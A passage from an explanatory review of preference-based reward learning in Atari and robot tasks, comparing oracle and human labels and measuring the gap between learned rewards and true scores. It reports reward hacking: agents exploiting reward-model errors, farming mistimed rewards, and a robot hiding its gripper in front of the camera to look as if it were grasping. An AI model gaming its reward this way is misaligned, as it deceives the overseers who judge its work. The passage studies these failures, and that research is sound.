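By this formula, the oracle labeled about 53 pairs after the first round of 100,000 steps and about 5 after the last. It provided half of the 6,300 later labels in the first quarter of training. In the reduced schedules, every batch was proportionally smaller, so the smallest schedule began with only 83 labels.

More labels did not reliably raise scores. Agents needed very few oracle labels for Pong in any version of the experiment. In BeamRider, agents without recordings did best with few labels and worse with more. Breakout and Seaquest showed no clear trend. Breakout scores were especially noisy because they depend heavily on whether the agent discovers how to send the ball through a gap and behind the wall of bricks.

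Oracle labels alone were not enough in the games that are hardest to explore. When an agent almost never scores, almost all the comparisons are ties. Agents without recordings made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels did not help them in Hero.

Recordings of the expert helped with this problem. With them, more labels raised the scores in all three games and in Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, an agent with recordings and the shortest schedule did better than one with 6,800 labels and no recordings. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set. In Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly, the recordings hurt performance.

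Ibarz and colleagues also compared their agents with agents that used the same algorithm and recordings but received the true reward at every step. The agents in the first column below received the full schedule of oracle labels and the automatic labels that favor the expert. The last column gives the expert's average score.

| Game | Oracle labels | True reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
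| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

The agents with labels scored higher than the other agents in Pong and Private Eye and lower in the other seven games. They reached 79 percent of the other agents' score in BeamRider, a little over 60 percent in Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, and about a third or less in Hero and Breakout. In Seaquest they reached only 4 percent, for the same reasons that their submarine stayed underwater.

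The researchers warn that the table's comparison is uneven, since their agents had feedback on less than 1 percent of their steps. But their agents also had an advantage, because the automatic labels gave them guidance that did not come from the score. This matters most in Private Eye, where ordinary comparison labels seriously damaged performance unless the researchers added the automatic ones, and where imitating the expert is hard to beat even with the true reward. The 52,000 points therefore probably come more from the expert than from the oracle.

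In other games, the extra guidance seems to have held the agents back. With 6,800 oracle labels and no recordings, the 2018 agents scored 100 in Breakout, 1,600 in Enduro and 1,000 in Seaquest, all higher than the scores in this table. The expert never sent the ball behind the wall in Breakout, so labels that always favored the expert taught the agent to value a weaker strategy.

### Removing parts of the method

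The 2018 experiment varied the number of labels, the recordings and the automatic labels. Running three versions of it with four schedules on nine games, three times each, took 324 runs and about 1.06 million oracle labels. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person gives 750 labels an hour, so people would have needed about 1,400 hours to give that many.

Christiano and colleagues used the oracle to find out which parts of their method mattered. They changed one part at a time and trained new agents, with five runs and 700 labels per robot task. For Atari, they used three runs and 5,500 labels per game, with minor exceptions. They most emphasized the poor results of training without fresh labels. The other changes were to how they chose the pairs, how they fitted the reward model and what they asked the oracle.

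#### Choosing the pairs

On some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better than choosing those on which the three reward models disagreed most. Disagreement only roughly predicts how much a label will help. The models may disagree about a pair because their training data didn't include that behavior, in which case a label helps a lot, or because the clips are almost equally good, in which case it adds little.

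The researchers also trained a single reward model instead of three. This removed the averaging of models and also meant that pairs had to be chosen at random, since there were no longer several models' predictions to compare. Only a comparison with the runs that used three models and random pairs isolates the benefit of averaging. The paper plots both sets of results but does not discuss this comparison in the text.

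Ibarz and colleagues dropped both features because, in their tests, choosing pairs by disagreement was no better than choosing at random, and training several models slowed down the updates. Other researchers still chose pairs by disagreement, and *B-Pref* did so for both methods it compared.

#### Preventing overfitting

A network trained on a few hundred or a few thousand labels can memorize them without learning anything that applies to new clips. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37 percent of the labels from each reward model and measured its loss on them. They penalized large weights and adjusted the penalty to keep this loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. In one test they removed the penalty and relied on dropout alone, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. They plot the results without commenting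 on them, as with the single reward model. The 2018 study kept the adjustable penalty and also added random noise to the images.

#### Shortening the clips

In the robot tasks, the researchers also shortened the clips to a single step. They found large differences in performance and concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. A set of 700 pairs of single steps contains only 1,400 steps of labeled behavior, while 700 pairs of normal clips, at 15 to 60 steps each, contain between 21,000 and 84,000. The researchers did not try single-step clips in Atari, where the reward model needs several consecutive frames to evaluate a single moment.

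An oracle can label a long clip as easily as a short one, so these runs can't show which length is best for people. The researchers found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so cutting clips below one or two seconds saved hardly any labeling time. The team chose the shortest length at which understanding the clip no longer took up most of the labeling time.

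#### Asking for scores

The simulated robots learned much less well when the oracle gave each clip's total reward instead of a comparison, probably because the rewards differed in scale. The reward model had to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the true total, which gives large rewards a lot of influence. A prediction of 900 for a clip worth 1,000 adds 10,000 to the loss, while a prediction of 0 for a clip worth 10 adds only 100, even though the second prediction misses the clip's entire reward. With comparisons, the model only has to get the difference in reward between two clips roughly right.

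The researchers used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially in the robot tasks. The oracle gives both kinds of answer consistently, so its runs measure only how each kind affects the reward model.

#### Changes that did not help

Because simulated labels took no human time, Ibarz and colleagues could also test ideas that helped little or not at all. Showing the reward model the agent's actions as well as the screen did not improve performance, and neither did asking for labels on pairs of clips that both came from the expert. Sharing image-processing layers between the reward model and the agent, which both have to interpret the same game's images, made training unstable. Starting the reward model with image-processing layers from a network trained on photographs slightly reduced the number of labels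 it needed, but only in a few games.

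## Measuring the gap between the learned reward and the score

An agent can earn a lot of learned reward and still score badly in the game. The difference between the two is the proxy–true gap. Simple subtraction can't measure it, because Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05, while scores in some games reached tens of thousands. They therefore studied the gap indirectly, by checking how well the reward model predicted its labels, plotting the learned reward against the score, and training new agents on finished reward models.

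### Four explanations for a low score

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons why an agent trained on comparison labels might score badly:

- The reward model does not fit the labels.
- The agent does not maximize the learned reward.
- The labeler makes mistakes.
- The labeler wants something other than a high score.

An oracle labeler is a program that calculates every label from the game score, so its labels contain no mistakes and reflect no other goal. Any failure can therefore only come from the reward model or the agent. If a reward model trained on human labels follows the score less closely than one trained on oracle labels, the difference must come from the people's mistakes or their goals.

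The 2018 runs don't fit this scheme perfectly. The oracle subtracted a penalty at the end of a game, but the score doesn't include that penalty. The researchers compared the score with oracle-trained reward models, which had also learned from the automatic labels that favored the expert, and some of these labels may have contradicted the score.

The list also omits the case where a reward model fits all its labels but gives wrong rewards in situations that none of the labeled clips show. An agent can maximize such a model's reward and still play badly. This is one form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways the designer did not intend, and it caused the worst failures in the study.

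### How well the reward model fits its labels

Ties keep the reward model's loss above zero even if its predictions are as good as they can be. If the model gives the first clip a probability $p$ of winning and the label is a tie, the pair adds

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

to the loss. This is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. A pair with a winner can add almost nothing. If $q$ is the share of ties among the labels, the average loss per label therefore cannot fall below $0.693\,q$. Ibarz and colleagues plotted this floor next to the actual loss for each game. The floor moved during training because new labels changed the share of ties.

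Suppose a game produces 1,000 labels, of which 400 are ties. The floor on the average loss is $0.4 \times 0.693 \approx 0.277$, so a reward model with an average loss of 0.35 is 0.073 above it. If the model predicts the ties perfectly, all of the excess comes from the 600 pairs with a winner, at about 0.12 each, which corresponds to giving the winner a probability of about 89 percent. With only 50 ties, the floor would be 0.035, and the same loss would correspond to a probability of about 72 percent.

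(The allowance for random answers raises the true minimum slightly. It stops the model from giving any winner more than 95 percent, so each pair with a winner adds at least 0.05.)

In BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed fairly close to the floor. In Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, it was 50 to 100 percent above the floor. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times the floor, yet the agent drove well and easily outscored the expert.

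The single-point differences between nearly identical clips explain the high loss. Suppose 5 percent of the pairs are exact ties and another 30 percent are nearly identical clips whose scores differ slightly. A reward model that can't distinguish the nearly identical clips will predict about 50 percent for each of those pairs, which adds $0.3 \times 0.693 \approx 0.21$ to the average loss. The floor counts only the exact ties and is about 0.035, so the loss is seven times the floor even if the model predicts every other pair perfectly. The missed differences hardly matter for driving, and Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned reward correlated highly with the score.

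A loss close to the floor can also be misleading. If 90 percent of the labels are ties, the floor is 0.624. A reward model that has learned nothing and gives every pair 50 percent has a loss of 0.693, which is only 11 percent higher. The good results in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where ties were very common, are therefore weak evidence that the model had learned what earns points. The plots also show the loss on labels the model had trained on, so they don't measure how well it judged new behavior.

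### Plotting the learned reward against the score

To compare the two rewards directly, Ibarz and colleagues took an agent and its reward model at the end of a successful run and stopped training both. They then added up the learned reward and the true reward over stretches of the agent's play. Some stretches were 25 steps long, the length of a clip, and others were 1,000 steps, or a little over a minute. Each stretch became a point on a plot. If the learned reward matches the true one apart from its scale and zero point, all the points lie on a straight line:

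$$\sum_t \hat r_t = a \sum_t r_t + b, \qquad a > 0$$

The scale $a$ and the constant $b$ do no harm, since they leave the order of any two stretches of equal length unchanged.

With oracle labels, the points lay reasonably close to a line in most games, and closer over 1,000 steps than over 25. The match was worse in several games when the labels came from people. In Q\*bert, where the player earns points by changing the color of tiles, the reward model even distinguished clips in which the agent covered one tile from clips in which it covered two. The researchers concluded that a poor fit was not the main cause of low scores.

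However, long stretches can hide timing errors. Suppose the model rewards the agent ten steps before it picks up a prize. If the experimenters cut the play into stretches of 25 steps, the reward and the points will land in different stretches 40 percent of the time, and the plot will look scattered. With stretches of 1,000 steps, this happens only 1 percent of the time, so the same model looks almost perfect.

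An early reward is harmless if the agent always goes on to take the prize, but another agent might walk toward the prize, collect the learned reward, turn back and start again. If each trip takes 25 steps, it collects the reward 40 times in 1,000 steps without earning a point. The labels do little to prevent this because they don't show which moment of a clip earned the points. Ibarz and colleagues say that the learned reward matches the score less closely over short stretches, which makes it exploitable in games where an agent can take advantage of badly timed rewards.

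The plots probably also show the method at its best. For the oracle labels, the researchers used the reward model from the most successful run in each game, and they tested it only on play by an agent that had already learned to do well.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, showed how much a test on one agent's play can miss. They reduced plots of this kind to a single number, the distance

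$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the total rewards that two reward functions give to the same episodes. The distance is 0 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 1 if they lie on a falling one. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22.

They then designed a reward function, called Mirage, to make the measure fail. In their task, a simulated point mass has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where Mirage is higher than it is at the goal. An expert hardly ever goes near that spot, so the distance between Mirage and the true reward was less than 0.00001 on the expert's episodes. Yet agents trained on Mirage averaged a true return of −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. When the researchers mixed the expert's episodes with random movement, which sometimes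 reached the remote spot, the distance rose to 0.17.

### Comparing reward functions without an agent

Testing a reward function by training an agent on it also has drawbacks. Gleave and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because its learning algorithm is weak, even if the reward is right, and can succeed even if the reward is wrong. For example, if the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent will still go to A. The error shows only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C instead of B.

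They therefore proposed a way to compare two reward functions directly, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The main difficulty is that very different rewards can encourage the same behavior. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, a designer can add $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The additions cancel out along any path, apart from a term that depends only on where the path starts, so the best policy doesn't change. This is called potential shaping. EPIC first removes it by replacing each reward $R(s,a,s')$ with

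$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $a$ is the action taken and the average runs over randomly drawn states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping become identical. EPIC then calculates the distance $D$ from the correlation between the transformed rewards on a sample of single moves.

In the maze, a reward model trained on comparisons from an oracle had an EPIC distance of 0.06 to 0.10 from the true reward, depending on the sample. New agents trained on it earned −5.6 on average, almost as much as agents trained on the true reward. They also did well in a second maze with the wall in a different place. So a reward learned from oracle comparisons can train a new agent well, at least in a simple task.

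Gleave and colleagues also proved a guarantee. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for the rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_A$ be the expected return under $R_A$. Then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

Here $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the size of the rewards in the sample, and $K$ is large if either policy often makes moves that are rare in the sample. The guarantee is useless if the sample leaves out somewhere the agent will go, which is why EPIC failed to detect Mirage on the expert's episodes.

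*STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance of this type is sound. A distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small loss relative to the difference in return between the best and worst policies. The bound above does not give that guarantee, because the rewards can be large even when the choice of policy makes little difference to the return.

### Training new agents on a frozen reward model

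Ibarz and colleagues also tested their reward models by training new agents on them. In each game, they froze the reward model from the best run with the full label schedule, then trained an agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps without any further labels. They expected learning to be easier for the new agent because its reward was based on every label from the first step and never changed.

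The new agents did not score significantly higher in any game than agents whose reward model kept receiving labels, and they scored much lower in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the one run plotted for each of these three games, the agent discovered behavior that the reward model overvalued, and the learned reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

These agents did maximize the learned reward, and the same reward models had guided successful agents earlier. The new agents had probably reached situations that the labeler never saw from the first agents, so the models had no labels for those situations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model's loss was close to the floor and its rewards followed the score well, so neither check revealed the problem.

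Choosing the best run makes these failures more convincing, because an unusually poor reward model can't explain them. It also makes the other six games weaker evidence of how an average model would do. With only one run plotted per game, the curves show what the failure looked like but not how often or how early it happened.

Christiano and colleagues had seen a related failure a year earlier. In one test, they collected all the oracle labels at the start of training, and the agents performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that kept repeating the same sequence of events.

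According to the researchers, a reward model trained only on early behavior captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, an untrained player misses the ball most of the time and rarely wins a point, so the first clips would have shown many lost points and very few won. A reward model could learn from these clips that missing the ball is bad without learning that beating the opponent is good, and an agent that maximizes this reward gains nothing by ending a volley.

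The 2018 result is more worrying because the frozen models had been trained on labels collected throughout a successful run, including labels on skilled play. These labels covered much more of the game than those in the Pong experiment, but they all described another agent's behavior.

### Whether fresh labels prevent exploitation

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they stopped collecting labels. They conclude that keeping a labeler in the loop is an effective way to prevent it in Atari. If an agent starts to exploit an error in the reward model, the exploit will appear in its recent play, from which the researchers sample clips for labeling. The oracle's labels reflect the few points these clips earn, and the next update of the model lowers their reward.

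Even a tie can correct the error. Suppose that a clip of the exploit and the clip it is compared with both earn no points. If the model's predicted total is 3 units higher for the exploit, the tie adds about 1.24 to the loss, compared with a minimum of 0.69 when the totals are equal. The update will push the two totals closer together.

How quickly this works depends on how often the exploit appears. In each of the last rounds of a full run, the oracle labeled only about five pairs, or ten clips, from 100,000 steps of play. An exploit that takes up a tenth of the agent's time has a 65 percent chance of appearing in at least one of ten random clips. If it takes up a hundredth, the chance is only about 10 percent, and the labeler would need seven rounds to have a better than even chance of seeing it. People would notice it later still, because they labeled clips about every six hours, or about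 every 12 rounds of training.

The agent can therefore exploit an error for a while before any label corrects it. In some runs with fresh labels, Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. They claim only that these drops did not last.

The experiment also can't show that the fresh labels alone made the difference. With continuing labels, the reward model changed after every round, so the agent never had long to exploit any one version, whereas an agent trained on a frozen model had 50 million steps to search for errors in the same reward. A run in which the reward model kept changing but received no information about the new agent would have helped to separate the effect of the changes from the effect of the new information, but the researchers report none.

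Fresh labels also did not close the gap in every game. In Seaquest, the oracle labeled the agent's play throughout the run, but the submarine never surfaced for air. Ibarz and colleagues do not count this failure as reward hacking.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the use of fresh labels in training language models. Their labeler was a gold reward model, a fixed network with 7 billion parameters whose judgments they treated as the truth. In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and used its output to train the language model.

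The experiments tested for overoptimization, in which further training against a learned reward makes the true or gold reward fall. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, but a small amount remained after four rounds in every version of the experiment. The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable, but when training continued from a later version, the model often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

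This result is less encouraging than the one in Atari, where the damage was temporary. However, four large rounds are very different from 500 small ones, and an agent that gets new labels every 100,000 steps has less time to learn bad behavior.

### Rewards that work for only one agent

The frozen-model test, which took up about half a page of the 2018 paper, was the subject of a whole study by McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model for HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that has to run, on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. A simulated labeler supplied the comparisons in batches throughout training, choosing at random but with a higher probability of picking the clip with more true reward. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it.

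The researchers varied how long the first agent practiced between batches while keeping the number of labels the same. For each setting, they ran the whole process ten times and trained five new agents on each finished reward model. With more practice, the first agent earned more true reward, but the new agents earned less. They could easily have missed this problem if they had evaluated only the first agent, as most earlier studies did.

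To explain this, they hypothesize that a well-practiced agent provides too few examples of bad behavior. In runs with 8 million steps of practice, most of the labeled clips earned a high true reward. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the range from bad to good more evenly. A new agent starts by moving at random, so it needs a reward that distinguishes bad running from slightly better running. The reward model from the longer runs had few labels for learning this difference.

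By this argument, Christiano and colleagues' 2017 practice of discarding old labels would have made their Atari reward models less useful to new agents, since the oldest labels cover the worst play. They did not train new agents on the finished reward models, so their results can't confirm this.

The design of the reward model matters too. In a small grid world with two rooms, McKinney and colleagues compared a single reward model with the average of five. The first agents mostly stayed in the rewarding room, so the labels contained little information about the other room. A single model sometimes gave high rewards there by accident, and many new agents pursued those rewards and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five models made these rewards smaller, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first one. The first agents performed about equally well with one model or five.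 Ibarz and colleagues did not average several models, which may have made their frozen models easier to exploit. But nobody has shown that averaging would have prevented the agents' failure in Montezuma's Revenge, and McKinney and colleagues warn that remedies from small experiments may not work at a larger scale.

Retraining and EPIC can also lead to different conclusions. In another grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true one grew after 400,000 steps, but new agents trained on the learned reward did no worse. A large distance can come from errors in places that no agent has a reason to visit.

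Other kinds of reward learning show the same difference in results between first and later agents. Gleave and colleagues tried two versions of a method that infers a reward from expert demonstrations. In the maze, the agents trained alongside the reward earned −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible result, while new agents trained on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the cause inside the learned rewards. They trained reward models directly on the true reward from an expert's play in simple grid worlds and Atari games, then examined which parts of the image affected the output. In one grid world, the true reward was 1 when the agent covered a goal block. The learned reward depended on something else that happened at the same time, but it still produced good behavior. The researchers concluded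 that it would fail completely in a world with an added object that destroys the goal, because it would reward the agent for going to that object.

How much this counts against the 2018 method is debatable. If the goal is one agent that plays one game well, the experimenters can keep the agent and throw the reward model away. McKinney and colleagues accept this but argue that such a method has then learned a policy from preferences and not really a reward function. A reward function should also work for a stronger algorithm, a different network or a new copy of the same agent. By that standard, the learned rewards for Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye failed, although the agents trained alongside them did well.

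More recent work has had better results with retraining. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a flawed, human-written reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction to it. A simulated labeler again supplied the comparisons from a hidden true reward, this time between whole episodes. New agents trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring.

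Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained the new agents for more steps than the repair process used. This improved results in the pandemic task, but in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training continued for much longer. They advise anyone who reuses a repaired reward to train the new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair.

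## Human labels against oracle labels in the first studies

Both studies also trained agents on labels from people and graded those agents by the same hidden score. Agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as agents trained on oracle labels, or somewhat worse. The reason they did worse is harder to identify, since people can contradict the score either by mistake or because they want something else from the agent.

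### How people labeled the clips

Christiano and colleagues gave each contractor a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Before labeling an Atari game, contractors also had to play it for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. They then signed up for a time slot and opened a web page that kept showing them new pairs of clips. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the study, includes a picture of this page. Two clips of Q\*bert play side by side above four buttons, one for each clip, one for a tie and one for "can't tell".

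The researchers asked contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen", judging only by what they saw in the clips. Contractors chose a tie if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. The researchers asked them to use "can't tell" only when truly confused. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison, which left little time to count points.

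The contractors also had a short guide to good and bad behavior in each task, and someone who followed it perfectly would still have contradicted the oracle at times. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, contractors first compared how far the robot moved to the right and used its height only to break rough ties. The oracle compares the two clips' total rewards, with no such order of priorities. In Atari, contractors treated a clip that starts after the player's death as average play. Such a clip contains no points, so the oracle ranks it near the bottom in a game where the player usually scores.

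One of the researchers labeled the clips for Reacher, in which a robot arm reaches for a point, and Cheetah, in which a two-legged robot runs. Results on these two tasks are therefore no evidence of how well untrained people label clips.

### How many oracle labels a human label was worth

In the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient. At half the efficiency, 700 human labels helped the agent about as much as 350 oracle labels. In most Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer oracle labels. Human labels worked better than oracle labels on Ant, a four-legged robot, and in Enduro, apparently because they rewarded useful intermediate steps.

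These ratios are rough because Christiano and colleagues tested only one number of human labels per task and could compare each human curve only with the few oracle curves they had. The 40 percent figure comes from the two Atari schedules, since 3,300 labels is 40 percent fewer than 5,500.

In the comparison by Ibarz and colleagues, extra oracle labels raised the 2017 agents' scores only in Seaquest and Q\*bert, so matching the smaller schedule also means little in the other games.

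Q\*bert was also the game where human labels failed most clearly. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks and finishes a level by changing the color of every block. With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Q\*bert can be confusing and difficult to evaluate. Leike and colleagues write more bluntly that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Q\*bert and Breakout. Christiano and colleagues do not single out Breakout in this way.

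### Human labels together with recordings

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning and again told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. These agents also learned from the expert's recordings, but the researchers did not add the automatic labels that favor the expert. The researchers' estimate of labeling speed implies that a full schedule took about nine hours of human work.

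Agents with human labels scored about as well as agents with oracle labels in five of the nine games, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in BeamRider. In Pong, a few oracle labels were enough, but agents with human labels improved significantly when they had more of them.

Similar scores from human and oracle labels don't always mean that the human labels were good. In Seaquest and Private Eye, even oracle labels led to poor results, so it was hard to tell good labels from bad ones by the score.

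Q\*bert was among the five games with similar scores. People could evidently label it well enough to train an agent that had started by imitating an expert. This doesn't explain the failure a year earlier, because the 2018 study also used a different learning algorithm and chose its clips differently.

### Mistakes, disagreements and working hours

Besides the confusing clips in Q\*bert, Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons why human labels did slightly worse than oracle labels in Atari: human error, inconsistency between contractors labeling the same run, and the uneven rate at which contractors label.

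Disagreement between contractors can hide their preferences even if each contractor is careful. The guide for BeamRider, a game about shooting enemy ships, describes hitting an enemy as good and being shot as very bad. Suppose the player in one clip hits three enemies and is then shot, while nothing happens in the other clip. If half the contractors prefer the first clip and half prefer the second, the reward model will learn to assign the clips equal reward, even though no contractor thought they were equal.

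Uneven working hours cause a different problem: the reward model learns a lot about one stage of the agent's play and little about the next. An Atari run took about a day, so the agent played roughly two million steps an hour. A contractor who needs four seconds per comparison gives 900 labels in an hour, all on clips from about the same stage of training. These labels cover only 4 percent of the run but make up almost a third of the 3,000 recent labels that the reward model trains on. In the middle of a run, the oracle's schedule would have provided about 150 labels in that hour.

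In Hopper, the agent progressed irregularly, which the researchers attributed to a contractor who departed from the usual labeling schedule. The human curve in that task partly reflects when the contractor worked, and readers can't separate this effect from the quality of the judgments using the score alone. The researchers thought better management of the contractors might solve the inconsistency and timing problems.

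Timing differed in 2018 as well, when people labeled new clips much less often than the oracle did.

People can also be wrong because the clip is misleading. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that helped the labelers judge depth. An oracle that reads the object's position would not have made this mistake, and people labeling more clips from the same camera angle would probably have repeated it.

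A reviewer of the 2018 paper by Ibarz and colleagues noted that human labels nearly always seemed to do worse than oracle labels. The reviewer could not tell whether these labelers lacked experience or people are just bad at giving preferences, and worried that the second explanation would make the method less useful.

### Adding errors to the oracle's labels

To find out how much harm mistakes alone would do, Ibarz and colleagues made the oracle mislabel clips at several rates. They kept the other conditions the same as in the human experiments, with the full label schedule, the expert's recordings and no automatic labels. In the human experiments, they observed a mislabeling rate of between 5 and 10 percent. At these rates, errors had only a minor effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

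Random errors do little harm when there are enough labels for them to average out. Suppose that one kind of clip is clearly better than another, and that the labeler gets the comparison wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Without any allowance for random answers, the reward model fits these labels best when the better clip's total is higher by

$$\log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The difference between the two clips' totals is about 2.9 at an error rate of 5 percent and 2.2 at 10 percent. It shrinks as errors become more common, but the better clip keeps the higher total as long as the labeler is right more than half the time. The reward model's allowance for random answers also helps.

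Montezuma's Revenge has fewer useful labels to average over. The paper doesn't explain why the game is so sensitive to errors, but the large number of ties is a likely reason. Suppose that 90 percent of 6,800 pairs are ties and that a labeler makes errors on 10 percent of both the ties and the other pairs. The labeler would name a winner in 612 ties, pick the wrong clip in 68 of the other 680 pairs, and pick the right clip in 612. Labels that name a winner would then be wrong slightly more often than right. If errors never affected ties, 90 percent of the named winners would be correct. Ibarz and colleagues do not say whether the oracle's errors affected ties.

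### Separating mistakes from a difference of aims

The added errors help to separate the two causes of low scores that apply only to human labels, mistakes and a difference of aims. Let $S_0$ be the score with perfect oracle labels, $S_\varepsilon$ the score when the oracle makes as many errors as people do, and $H$ the score with human labels. Then

$$S_0 - H = (S_0 - S_\varepsilon) + (S_\varepsilon - H)$$

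The term $S_0 - S_\varepsilon$ is the part of the difference due to random mistakes, and $S_\varepsilon - H$ is the remainder.

In Breakout and Pong, human labels did clearly worse than oracle labels, even though random labeling mistakes did little harm in those games. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to people who cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. In Montezuma's Revenge, they attribute the gap both to the game's sensitivity to labeling mistakes and to people penalizing deaths, which don't reduce the score.

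The part that random mistakes can't explain may include consistent mistakes as well as a difference of aims. If a confusing clip leads people to misjudge the same event every time, their errors don't average out, and the reward model learns the wrong preference. Delays in human labeling and ordinary variation between runs can also affect $H$.

The observed error rate of 5 to 10 percent is uncertain too, because the paper does not explain how the researchers identified mistakes. If they counted every label that contradicted the score, the rate includes deliberate disagreements, and real mistakes were less common. In that case, random errors would explain even less of the poor results in Breakout and Pong.

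### What the reward models learned from people

A reviewer of the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the two against each other, both for reward models trained on human labels and for those trained on oracle labels. Plotting them this way checks the reward model directly, so it can reveal a problem with the labels even when the agent scores well.

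In Q\*bert, the model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions over stretches of 25 steps. Unlike the model trained on oracle labels, it did not reliably distinguish between the agent covering one tile and covering two. Over 1,000 steps, both models followed the score well. The pattern was similar in Hero.

A reviewer of the 2018 paper anticipated this kind of difficulty, asking whether many pairs had scores such as 23 and 24, or 2,000 and 2,003, which a person could order only by carefully estimating the reward for every action. The oracle always prefers the clip with one more tile. A person watching for a few seconds may well call the pair a tie, in which case the reward model learns that covering tiles is good but not how to distinguish small differences in their number.

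A model that gives the same reward for covering one tile as for covering two can still be useful over a longer period. A thousand steps contain as much play as 40 clips, and an agent that covers tiles in 30 of those 40 stretches collects much more learned reward than an agent that does so in 10. Agents trained with human labels also scored about as well as agents trained with oracle labels in both games, so losing the fine distinctions seems to have done little harm.

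In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the reward learned from human labels did not match the game score. These are the same three games in which human labels led to clearly lower scores. In Enduro, the rewards learned from human and oracle labels both matched the score well, especially over long stretches.

The plots favor the oracle, because the researchers could plot its best run but had only one human run. The human runs also lacked the automatic labels. A moderate difference between the two plots could therefore be due to something other than the human labelers.

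### One human run against an average

The 2017 scores have a similar weakness, because they compare one run trained on human labels with the average of several trained on oracle labels. Deep reinforcement learning results can differ greatly between runs, even with identical settings.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with a robot and a learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues had also used. They trained the running robot HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A statistical test comparing the two average curves gave a *p*-value of 0.0016, even though both groups used the same method. These agents learned from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues report that training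 on a learned reward is usually less stable, so their runs probably varied even more.

Suppose that human and oracle labels are equally good, and that single runs have scores with a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between one human run and the average of $n$ oracle runs then has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

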